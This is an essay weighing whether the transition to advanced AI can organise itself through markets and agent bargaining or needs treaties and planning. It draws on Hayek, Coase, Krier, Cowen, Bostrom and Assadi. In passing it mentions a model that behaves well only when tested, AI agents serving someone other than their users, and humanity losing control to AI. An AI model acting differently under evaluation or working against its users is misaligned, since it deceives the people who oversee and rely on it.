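# Will the transition to advanced AI organise itself, or does it need deliberate planning?

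## What it means for a transition to be unplanned

Advanced AI is AI that can do most human work, including AI research, at or above the level of human experts. Several companies are trying to build it, and if they succeed, it will change how people earn a living, how states compete and who holds power. Writers disagree about whether anybody needs to direct that change. Some expect it to go well, or well enough, through markets, competition, bargaining and gradual adaptation. Others expect the same process to lead to a bad outcome, or one nobody would have chosen, unless people first agree on limits and aims.

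Seb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that people will have to "muddle through". Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this will disappoint only people who want centralised guarantees. By contrast, the blogger Scott Alexander opens his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing Plan A*, by complaining that "nobody has a plan". He argues that reacting to problems as they come up will fail, because events may move too quickly and because a government has to know what it is aiming for before it can react sensibly. He recommends the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, until 2040.

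### Two ways a transition can take shape

A large technological transition is self-organising when its overall course results from many separate decisions and no one chooses that course. It is deliberately coordinated when those involved agree on shared limits, rules or aims for it, or when an authority imposes them.

A self-organising transition can involve a great deal of planning. A chip manufacturer plans its factories years ahead, and an AI company plans its next model. But nobody decides what all these plans should produce together. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described AI in roughly this way, as two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, both constrained only by money and physical limits.

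In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction about something smaller, an economy of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation. They call the economy "intentional" if somebody constructs it for a purpose and "emergent" if it appears as a side effect of many people adopting agents. In one of their examples, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way in return for virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. Every step in that deal is deliberate, but if millions of assistants start making such deals, the result is an economy that nobody decided to create. Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading towards such an economy by default.

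The distinction between planned and unplanned is one of degree, and it depends on the level at which one looks. Krier imagines homeowners who pool their AI agents into a bargaining club and quote a developer a single price for consent to a new building. They deliberately coordinate with one another, but their city's growth stays as unplanned as before. Technical standards that let different companies' agents work together are an intermediate case, because companies deliberately agree on them without deciding what people will do with the agents. The dispute is about deliberate coordination of the transition itself, such as a treaty on how fast AI may advance.

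### Where AI stands in December 2026

More than a billion people use AI, and AI agents can now carry out software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, they show that the newest models finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI also does a growing share of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, is about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range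 as 1.3 to 3 times, with AI's own research work probably causing most of the acceleration. The models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

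Researchers disagree about how quickly the remaining gap will close. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate how much AI has sped up researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, and better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. So if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. If that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, Naam finds that the lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI records in its internal work and 41 times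 Google's.

A fast transition makes the dangers that advocates of planning point to more pressing, but it also leaves them less time to negotiate. It makes gradual adaptation harder too, because courts, schools and labour markets take years to adjust.

### Why separate decisions can add up badly

Most of this debate relies on three ideas from economics, which apply to ordinary streets as much as to AI.

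An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A neighbour who clears a path with a leaf blower early on a Sunday, for example, imposes the noise on everyone else on the street. Krier cites a 1986 paper by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz which showed that externalities are the rule wherever information is imperfect and markets are incomplete, conditions that hold nearly everywhere. Economists had once treated them as exceptions.

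Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating a deal and enforcing it. Suppose a quiet Sunday morning is worth $10 to a household, and blowing leaves then rather than at noon is worth $4 to their neighbour. If the household paid the neighbour $7 to wait until noon, both would be better off. Hardly anyone makes such an offer, because they would have to knock on the door, raise an awkward subject, agree on a sum and then check every Sunday that the neighbour kept to it. That trouble outweighs the $6 the two sides would gain between them. Bargaining is harder still with forty households on the street, because they would first have to agree on who pays what. Krier's hope for AI rests on the idea that agents could do the finding, haggling and checking for almost nothing.

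A collective action problem is a situation in which each actor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off if everyone does it. For example, a local park might cost $10,000 a year to maintain and be worth $200 a year to each of a hundred households. If every household pays $100, each comes out $100 ahead. But one household's $100 buys only a hundredth of the maintenance, worth about $2 to that household, so each does better by keeping its money and hoping the others pay. If they all do this, the park decays. Krier gives a less clear-cut example from the pandemic. Many people who wanted airlines to require masks did not wear one on flights themselves, because they saw little value in being the only one. A person can sincerely want a rule for everybody and still see no point in following it alone, so they were not necessarily hypocrites.

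AI companies and governments may be in the same position as those passengers. A company that wants the whole industry to slow down can still lose by slowing down first, and analysts in the Plan A scenario tell the US government that it faces the same problem with China. Tomašev and colleagues find a similar problem in the agent economy, where how far a crisis among trading agents can spread to the human economy depends on everyone's choices together, so no single firm can separate the two economies.

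Writers disagree about planning largely because they disagree about which of these obstacles is the serious one. If the problem is mainly high transaction costs, better tools for bargaining will reduce it. If it is mainly a collective action problem among rivals with no authority above them, these tools will help only if the rivals can also trust one another to keep the deal.

### What there is to plan

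Krier trusts decentralised adaptation, in which people and their agents settle most conflicts by bargaining. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of AI. Tomašev and colleagues support designed rules and markets in which agents and their users choose for themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large-scale AI training and dangerous research. Their proposal includes verification because the parties do not trust each other.

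Planning the transition could mean planning the general rules, the pace of development, the design of the systems or the final outcome. These are separate things, so the positions need not be a straight choice for or against planning.

**General rules** are the laws of property, contract and liability. They set out what people may do and who pays when something goes wrong, but leave people to choose their own aims. Almost everybody accepts some planning here. Krier needs courts to enforce agreements, such as a delivery company's promise to pay a street's residents for its diesel fumes. He also wants the state to forbid some acts outright, such as making a pandemic pathogen, because nobody can sensibly put a price on them. The investor Marc Andreessen is much warier. In a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, he concedes that every country makes some online content illegal, but he expects any system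 for restricting AI to grow without limit and end up serving the large companies it was supposed to restrain.

**Pace** divides people more sharply. Under Plan A, the two governments would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous advances until development can continue without the risks they fear. Barnett and colleagues would go faster. They accept that barriers can delay a technology, and pace is the one thing they leave open to choice, although they are sometimes taken to say that nothing can be changed.

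**Design** concerns what kind of AI people build and what surrounds it. Tomašev and colleagues focus mostly on this, discussing auctions for sharing out scarce resources, a separate currency for agents, and digital credentials that let one agent check another. They are worried partly because of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have made share prices collapse faster than people could step in. Krier would leave most of the design to competing companies and their customers, within the law. Barnett and colleagues see a false choice between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them, because the agents will win on cost wherever anybody permits them. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Drago maintains that people can still favour some technologies over others.

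Planning **the final outcome** would mean deciding what society should look like afterwards, including who owns what, what people do all day, and which values the most powerful systems serve. Hardly anyone proposes to plan this in full. Alexander expects that even under Plan A each country would either give its AIs its own values or leave the matter to companies and individuals. Tomašev and colleagues come closer in one respect, with "mission economies" that would direct large amounts of computing towards goals a society has picked. Krier rejects planning outcomes altogether and wants them to be discovered through bargaining.

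The views form a range, and its two ends disagree most about pace, but they are closer together than the rhetoric suggests. The writer who trusts bargaining wants a state strong enough to ban whole categories of action. The people with the most detailed plan leave much of the destination open and do not want a world government in charge. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what those companies were doing.

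### What would count as going well

A modest standard for a beneficial outcome would be that humanity survives, most people end up better off than they are now, and no small group gains permanent control over everyone else. Few of these writers would object to any part of this standard, but they weigh the parts very differently, and several would add more.

Barnett and colleagues look forward to the automation of all jobs, mainly because they expect it to bring wealth and medical cures. Alexander considers a permanent "techno-oligarchy" a catastrophe only somewhat less bad than extinction. If AI cured diseases and created enormous wealth but left a few owners making every important decision, the transition could succeed by Barnett and colleagues' standard and fail by Alexander's.

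Fairness raises a similar problem. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay that favours large-scale bargaining, notes that the economic theory behind it does not address whether the resulting distribution is fair. Krier's example is a poor farmer who needs cash now and so sells a rich factory the right to pollute at a low price. Both parties consent and both gain, but many people would still call the result bad. It also matters how much people's values overlap. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that if people continue to share some values, spreading power widely lets them trade for things they all care about, provided that governance does not become too fragmented. If their values diverge completely, those gains disappear.

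Two people could therefore agree on every fact about markets and treaties and still disagree about planning. Someone who thinks mainly of patients waiting for a cure will focus on how many die during each year of delay, while someone more concerned with the generations that extinction would rule out will consider ten years of delay a small loss if it makes extinction less likely.

Some disputes in this field are different. Kokotajlo told Semafor in July 2026 that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and Alexander tells accelerationists such as Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen that Plan A would bring them growth and a cancer cure sooner than they expect. If Alexander is right about what they want, the two sides disagree about what an undirected transition would do, which is at least partly a question for theory and evidence.

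## The case that good order can emerge without a planner

The theoretical case for leaving the transition undirected begins with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority could gather the knowledge it would need to run an economy well. Hayek counted every decision about how to use resources as planning, so he did not object to planning itself. The dispute was about whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan separately.

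### Knowledge that nobody holds in full

Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing which flats are free this week. Facts like these change daily, and they disappear when officials compile statistics that lump together things of different location and quality. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

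That person still needs some information from elsewhere, and gets it from prices. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so the people who use those cut back too. Hardly any of them know why tin became more expensive, and they don't need to. Hayek admitted that the adjustment is never perfect, but he thought it a marvel that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone giving an order.

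Krier describes this local knowledge as tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words and reveal it only through their choices. Hayek's essay does not use the word. The addition matters because better data collection would ease the problem of facts being scattered and soon out of date, but a questionnaire cannot collect what people are unable to say.

AI might be able to collect this local knowledge anyway. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI shifts control towards the centre, because it can record local knowledge that people previously could not hand over and can process far more of it. If software can learn what a good shop manager knows from the shop's own records, head office has less reason to let the manager decide. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find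 that the early evidence largely fits. They also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation. Large firms would still compete and pay market prices, so this would be far from a planned economy, but we can't assume that Hayek's 1945 conclusion holds in a world with advanced AI.

Hayek's argument has other limits. Prices leave out externalities such as smoke, because a factory pays nobody for the air it pollutes. The argument is also weakest for the kind of knowledge Hayek conceded to experts. For example, it takes virologists to work out whether a change to a virus's genes would make it spread faster, because price movements don't contain that information.

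### Bargaining over harm

The economist Ronald Coase took up the missing price for smoke in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Most economists of the time wanted to make the factory pay for the damage, tax it, or keep it out of residential districts. Coase objected that stopping the smoke protects the neighbours but harms the factory. He argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and that the factory and its neighbours may be able to settle which one that is between themselves.

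Suppose a factory gains 100 from polluting, its neighbours lose 140 in total, and bargaining costs nothing. Together they are 40 better off without the smoke. If the law lets the factory pollute, the neighbours can offer it 120 to stop. Both sides are then better off, because the factory gets 120 instead of 100 and the neighbours pay 120 instead of losing 140. If the law instead gives the neighbours a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least 140 to pollute, which is more than the 100 it would gain, so it doesn't pollute. The smoke stops under either rule, and the rule affects only who ends up richer.

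Now suppose a deal costs 60 in meetings, lawyers and monitoring. If the neighbours hold the right, nothing changes, because nobody needed a deal. If the factory holds it, a deal would create 40 of value but cost 60, so nobody makes one and the smoke continues.

| Who holds the right | Cost of a deal | What happens | Factory | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 0 | Neighbours pay 120, smoke stops | +120 | −120 | 0 |
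| Neighbours | 0 | No deal, no smoke | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory | 60 | No deal, smoke continues | +100 | −140 | −40 |
| Neighbours | 60 | No deal, no smoke | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coase's example was a cattle-raiser whose third steer would destroy $3 of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, he has to pay the farmer $3 for keeping that steer. If he is not liable, keeping it means giving up the $3 the farmer would have paid him to get rid of it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size. Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing "very unrealistic", and he dropped it in the second half of his argument. People will then bargain to rearrange their rights only when the gain is larger than the cost of bargaining.

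In the factory example, that threshold is 40. If AI agents cut the cost of a deal from 60 to 5, the neighbours would buy the factory out, and the two sides together would be 35 better off. Much of the optimism about AI and bargaining comes from expecting similar gains in millions of conflicts that are too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

With slightly different numbers, regulation does better. A ban on the smoke that cost 30 to administer would leave the factory and its neighbours 10 better off in total than the failed bargain. Coase accepted this, and thought it especially likely where smoke affects many people, because bargaining is then expensive. He also believed that economists overrated regulation, because officials are fallible, face political pressure and have to apply general rules to cases they don't fit. The official here has to know that the neighbours' loss is larger than the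 factory's gain. If the factory gained 180, the ban would destroy 40 of value on top of the 30 it cost to run. Bargainers have to discover the same numbers, and each has a reason to exaggerate.

### An advocate for everyone

Krier would give every person an AI agent that acts as a personal advocate. If a delivery truck is about to turn into a street where a child has asthma, the truck's agent first has to find out whom the fumes would affect, which it can do at once if the residents' agents broadcast their terms. Each resident's agent has learned its user's preferences from conversations and past choices, so the child's family can ask a higher price than the people next door. The agents combine their prices into a single fee, and the truck's agent compares it with the cost of a detour, then pays or goes round. If it pays, an automated escrow can complete the deal by holding the money until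 both sides have done their part, and a company that cheats damages its reputation. A neighbour in labour on her way to hospital would pass free, because the other residents want her to get there.

Krier once lived in a part of London that closed its roads to most traffic at certain hours, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. Under his scheme, taxis could pay to cut through. He expects coalitions to matter most for poorer people, who today have little power against a large polluter. The agents of 10,000 residents could join together almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's emissions. Krier wants some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, to be settled by equal votes instead of payment, and he suggests public vouchers so that everybody can afford an agent. He is also encouraged by the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities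 that govern shared fisheries by their own rules.

Parts of this are already under development. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme for ARIA, a British public research agency, in which agents would negotiate and check agreements on people's behalf. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes contracts whose terms AI agents negotiate themselves.

The scheme is in slight tension with the argument about knowledge, because Krier wants agents to turn tacit wishes into explicit prices that other machines can read. In one example, a health insurer's agent looks at a person's eating habits and offers a lower premium if the person's own agent discourages sugary purchases. But once such wishes exist in a form an insurer can use, a large firm or a ministry could use them too. Krier proposes cryptography that lets an agent prove or combine facts without disclosing the underlying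 data. If that fails, the agents will have collected much of the knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could collect.

### People who hold out

Group bargaining can fail even when communication is easy. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each of them can demand most of the profit, and the project falls through even though everyone could have gained. Krier proposes a bargaining club for homeowners to solve this. Each member privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, all members receive the same price. Krier argues that members then do best to answer honestly, since an inflated entry may lead the developer to refuse but cannot raise the payout.

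This holds for most members, but not necessarily for the one with the highest minimum, who sets the price. Suppose the club has ten homeowners, the developer would pay up to $100,000 in total, and every member is paid the highest minimum anyone enters. Nine members would accept $5,000 each, while the tenth loves the view and wants $8,000. If all are honest, each gets $8,000. A member who would have taken $5,000 gains nothing by entering $7,000. But the tenth can enter $9,500 and receive it, because the total of $95,000 is still within the developer's limit. The tenth has no reason to overstate if the developer has to name a price before the members enter their minimums. But a developer who then names $7,000 each loses a deal that both sides would have accepted at $8,000. And if membership is voluntary, as Krier suggests it can be, a determined holdout can stay outside the club.

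Krier suggests reducing the votes of people who keep naming absurd prices, or charging them a yearly percentage of the price they claim. At 1%, someone who values a house at $10 million in order to block a building would owe $100,000 a year. He would also make any group that vetoes a project compensate the wider public for higher rents and longer commutes. Agents would add up these losses, which are too small and scattered for anyone to fight over today. These measures would probably deter many holdouts, but they are not voluntary bargains, because some authority has to levy the charge and decide how much the public lost.

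Some agreements also fail even when the parties can negotiate without difficulty. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm's layoffs hurt other firms through the product market, so firms collectively automate more than is good for them. A firm cannot fix this by bargaining with its own workers, because much of the harm falls outside the firm. An agreement among all the firms would cover that harm, but it would fall apart because each firm does better by automating while the rest hold back. Agents could make promises binding on the firms that signed, but each firm would still prefer to stay out while the others signed.

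### What economists expect from cheaper deals

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce the profit firms make from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use the phone. An agent can compare thousands of options, and because its time costs so little, it could start haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

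They also hope agents will make practical some kinds of market that have so far taken people too much effort. Economists have known since 1962 of a procedure that matches two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. It requires participants to rank all their options, which few people will do for thousands of jobs. An agent could work out the ranking from a plain-language description of a person's preferences. Agents could also ask awkward questions safely. If every applicant's agent asks an employer every permitted question, asking about maternity leave reveals nothing about the applicant.

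Making transactions easier can also cause problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, people will apply for hundreds, and employers will struggle to find the right candidate. Employers will also lose what they used to learn from an applicant's willingness to make the effort. Firms may respond to better-informed customers by making their prices harder to understand. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to make prices converge, which largely did not happen. They leave open who will gain from agents and whether the overall effect will be good.

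Two of their concerns apply to Krier's scheme. One person can invent many identities, so a coalition of 10,000 residents would be much less useful if 9,000 of them were fake. Agents may also serve someone other than their users. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents, since unhappy customers can switch. But a shopping platform that supplies its own agent can steer people towards what it wants to sell, and it may restrict the agents customers bring from elsewhere. Customers will also find it hard to inspect what two agents have agreed.

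Even loyal agents can miss out on a good deal for trivial reasons. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), one agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the other stops negotiating after two.

Many of the remedies that Shahidi and colleagues discuss are rules for a whole marketplace, such as a fee for each post or a way to prove that an account belongs to a unique human. Easier bargaining may reduce the need to direct what people trade while increasing the need to design the marketplace itself.

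### What is left to the state

Krier concedes a good deal to government. Before anyone can bargain over noise, somebody has to decide whether people start with a right to make it or a right to quiet. In Coase's frictionless case, that choice affects only who gets richer. Krier points out that wealth then affects what people can afford to bid, and that people usually demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. So the choice of starting rights can change the outcome even when bargaining is easy. He regards that choice as constitutional, and would begin with the rights that courts have already worked out and let democratic politics revise them. That is reasonable for noise and smoke, which courts have dealt with for centuries, but they have had far less time to consider whether people whose work trained an AI system deserve a share of what it earns.

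Bargaining with a government also runs into a commitment problem, which means that one party can't credibly bind itself to keep an agreement. A company that breaks a contract can be taken to court, but a ruler who controls the courts can promise to respect people's property, take what they offer in return, and seize the property next year. Krier, who credits the point to the economist Daron Acemoglu, replies that public records of agreements would make such theft politically damaging and that automated audits would expose corruption. These measures should restrain officials who fear exposure, but they would do little against a ruler who no longer needs anyone's support. One of the main worries about advanced AI is that it could put somebody in that position.

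Krier would extend outright bans, such as the one on making a pandemic pathogen, to any "recipe for ruin", a discovery that lets one person threaten civilisation. How much he concedes depends on what counts as such a recipe. If building superintelligence is itself a gamble with everyone's lives, his own reasoning would allow a state to forbid it, as advocates of a treaty want. He resists this conclusion because he expects advanced AI to be a great variety of specialised agents rather than a single all-powerful machine, since running the most general model for every task would cost too much. He may well be right about the cost, but the largest models, from which many of those agents would be derived, could still be dangerous in themselves.

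### Taking the plunge

While Hayek was concerned with facts that somebody knows but no planner can collect, Tyler Cowen's argument is about facts that nobody knows yet. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he writes that no one foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that no one can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI. He concludes that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He thinks people who reason at length about such futures talk themselves into pessimism, because it is much easier to describe destruction than to see how everything might fit together.

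Cowen also argues that nobody can choose to stand still. In his view, most living Americans have lived only in an unusually calm period, when their country was dominant and no truly radical technology arrived. He thinks that calm is ending anyway, so people may as well get the benefits of more intelligence from the upheaval, with America rather than China in the lead. He advises readers to "take the plunge", though he supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

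Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing how something will turn out is no reason to expect it to turn out well. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they didn't know what it would do. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want would not reduce the chance of disaster to 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely and a clever person can always add more. Past cases do not supply an obvious starting estimate either. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have failed to kill humanity, but by Alexander's count a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human ancestry, and each time the older species died out. Alexander put the chance of extinction from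 AI at 33%, and complained that Cowen offered no figure, only the phrase "distant possibility".

Alexander's logic is sound. If the medium term is unknowable, nobody can say that it will be fine. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and radical uncertainty should count against that forecast as much as against a gloomy one.

Other critics built on Cowen's concession that people can predict the short-term effects of a technology, "albeit imperfectly". An engineer can tell that a reactor design might melt down without forecasting the future of nuclear power, and a laboratory can test whether a model would help a novice make a weapon without knowing what society will look like in 2050. Fast progress brings dangers that looked remote in 2023 into the near future, where Cowen allows some foresight, but it also causes more surprises each year, so people may not be able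 to see as far ahead as they could before.

Cowen's argument works best against detailed blueprints, since a plan drawn up today for the economy of 2050 would probably be obsolete long before then. It is weaker against people who want to slow down, because few of them propose to stop altogether. Someone who accepts that we will have to adopt advanced AI eventually can still ask for safety checks first. Cowen's better reason for going ahead is his belief that no international agreement was available. That is a claim about politics, and its truth doesn't depend on how unpredictable AI is.

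### Learning from failure

If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, one alternative to planning is to try it, see what goes wrong and correct it. Market societies have institutions for this. Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it, which gives the next producer a reason to be careful. Insurers have to pay claims, so they charge careless customers more and often insist on precautions. Recalls let manufacturers repair or withdraw faulty products already on sale. If the brakes fail on one in ten thousand cars of a particular model, drivers report crashes and investigators trace them to one part. The company then compensates the victims and recalls the model, and its rivals check their own brakes, without anyone having had to predict the fault.

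This works only if people notice the failure soon enough to act. Users may never complain about a shopping agent that overpays by 2%, because they see only that the groceries arrived. A model that behaves well only when tested is a more serious case. Delay also does more harm with software than with cars, since a company can send the same fault to millions of users in a day.

People also have to be able to tell who is responsible for the failure. According to Shahidi and colleagues, there is still no agreement on who should pay when an agent causes harm. It might be the person who delegated a decision to the agent, the person who relied on its output, or the firm that built or deployed it, whether or not that firm was careless. In 2024 the European Union extended its product liability rules to software and software updates. This should help a customer injured by one faulty product, but it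 helps less when thousands of agents from different companies, each following its owner's instructions, bring down a market together.

Finally, the failure has to be one that society can survive and somebody can pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, a thousandth of the expected damage. Insurance would close that gap only if an insurer had trillions to pay out, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. People have to learn about failures on this scale beforehand, from tests and near misses, and somebody needs the authority to hold a system back until it passes its tests.

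## The case that competition leads where nobody would choose to go

Liability, insurance and testing guard against accidents. But a transition could also go badly without any accident or malice, if everybody responded sensibly to competition and the combined result was a world that none of them wanted.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) examined the belief that past progress is good reason to expect the undirected evolution of genes, ideas or technology to keep leading in desirable directions. He called this the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. The view rests on an impressive record, in which evolution has produced minds and language, and the last few centuries have brought much longer lives and far greater wealth.

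One of Bostrom's objections is that this record may owe a lot to luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before an intelligent species evolves. Every intelligent species would still live on one of the other planets and look back on an unbroken history of success. We would therefore expect to see a history like ours whether the odds were good or terrible. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. The objection has less force against the recent record, since people would have been around to notice if living standards had stagnated after 1800.

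Bostrom's other objection is that even a reliable trend can end. He sets sudden catastrophes aside and describes two futures in which the world keeps growing richer and more complex but loses what makes it worth having.

The first future, the "mindless outsourcers", starts with uploads, which are people who have had their brains scanned and now run as software. An upload can buy arithmetic from a specialist module more cheaply than it can do sums itself. Later it buys language skills, and eventually a module that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result may be an advanced economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom objects to this future because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, not because the minds are made of silicon. He also accepts that a roughly human bundle of abilities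 might turn out to be the most efficient one, in which case this would not happen.

In Bostrom's "all work and no fun" scenario, the workers stay conscious, but competition favours those who do nothing except repetitive work. Humour, music, friendship and sport helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or at least didn't stop them, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that this will remain true.

An optimist could reply that play and art are useful as signals, since a good joke shows that its teller is clever, much as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy. Bostrom answers that many such displays serve to attract mates, which software that copies itself doesn't need to do. Advanced minds might also prove their qualities more efficiently through an audit, as a bank checks an applicant's statements and ignores their expensive watch. And some signals that take great effort or risk, such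 as gang violence, have no value in themselves.

### Prosperity as a passing phase

Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible today would donate to a sperm or egg bank as often as they could. Few people do, because evolution gave us a desire for sex and an attachment to our children, but no great wish to have as many as possible. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires have not adapted to present conditions. Children also take about fifteen years to mature. For both reasons, the economy has been able to grow faster than the population, which it must do for average income to rise.

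Software has neither of these brakes. A copy of an upload or an AI system is mature as soon as it is made, and Bostrom thinks such a population could double in days. If it doubled every week, one mind would become more than a thousand in ten weeks, and average income would fall unless the economy also doubled every week. Without some limit on copying, incomes would fall until the copies could barely afford to run. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Thomas Malthus predicted around 1800 that population growth would keep workers poor, and he may have been wrong only about the period we live in.

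### Why Bostrom arrives at a singleton

People who value art and leisure could pay for them, as they do now. Bostrom gives three reasons why that might not be enough. More efficient competitors might take their property, by force or by getting governments to change the law. The owners' descendants might come to want other things. And paying for worthwhile lives to survive into the far future is a collective action problem, like paying for the upkeep of a park.

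A country could tax the outsourcers and subsidise everybody else. But this would make it less productive than countries that didn't, and over time it would fall behind them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could steer the process. It could be a world government, a stable alliance of great powers, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. It could also be limited, leaving most of life alone and permitting useful, harmless machines.

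Bostrom doesn't claim that these futures are likely. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that competition leads towards them by default or that it doesn't. He also treats whether anyone should promote a singleton now as a separate question, because a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. His paper is a good reason to be less confident in undirected progress, but we can't work out from it how much less confident to be.

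### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes compromises that leave everybody slightly dissatisfied, because the parties would have accepted them in a negotiation. It also excludes competition that somebody set up for a purpose, such as an election. The main historical example is the spread of farming.

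In Assadi's model, three things could prevent such a future:

- A world government could ban practices that help the people who adopt them but have long-run effects nobody wants.
- Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same by agreement among separate states, which have already managed to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- A strong defensive advantage would let people protect themselves cheaply enough to ignore their competitors.

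If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 70%, 60% and 50%. Then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the chance is at least 21%. This assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. A 10% chance of either happening would lower the figure to about 19%.

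Assadi proposes no numbers, but uses the formula to argue that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss an evolutionary future. That is a little too strong, because someone who gives each safeguard an 80% chance of arriving if the earlier ones fail would put the chance of an evolutionary future at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or under 1%. They have to be fairly optimistic about all three safeguards, but not certain of any. Few people who study international politics would give a world government an 80% chance, though, and with a lower figure there, the other two would have to be higher to keep the result under 1%.

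The assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three safeguards is more doubtful. Many practices survive today although they put countries at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is that many governments restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. Assadi replies that such practices may survive only temporarily. Technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate inefficient customs, but it may do so if progress eventually slows. That is plausible over thousands of years but much less certain over fifty. If an evolutionary future were only 60% likely without the safeguards, the 21% in the example would shrink to about 13%. The 21% could also be too low, because a world government might fail to use its power or might collapse after a while.

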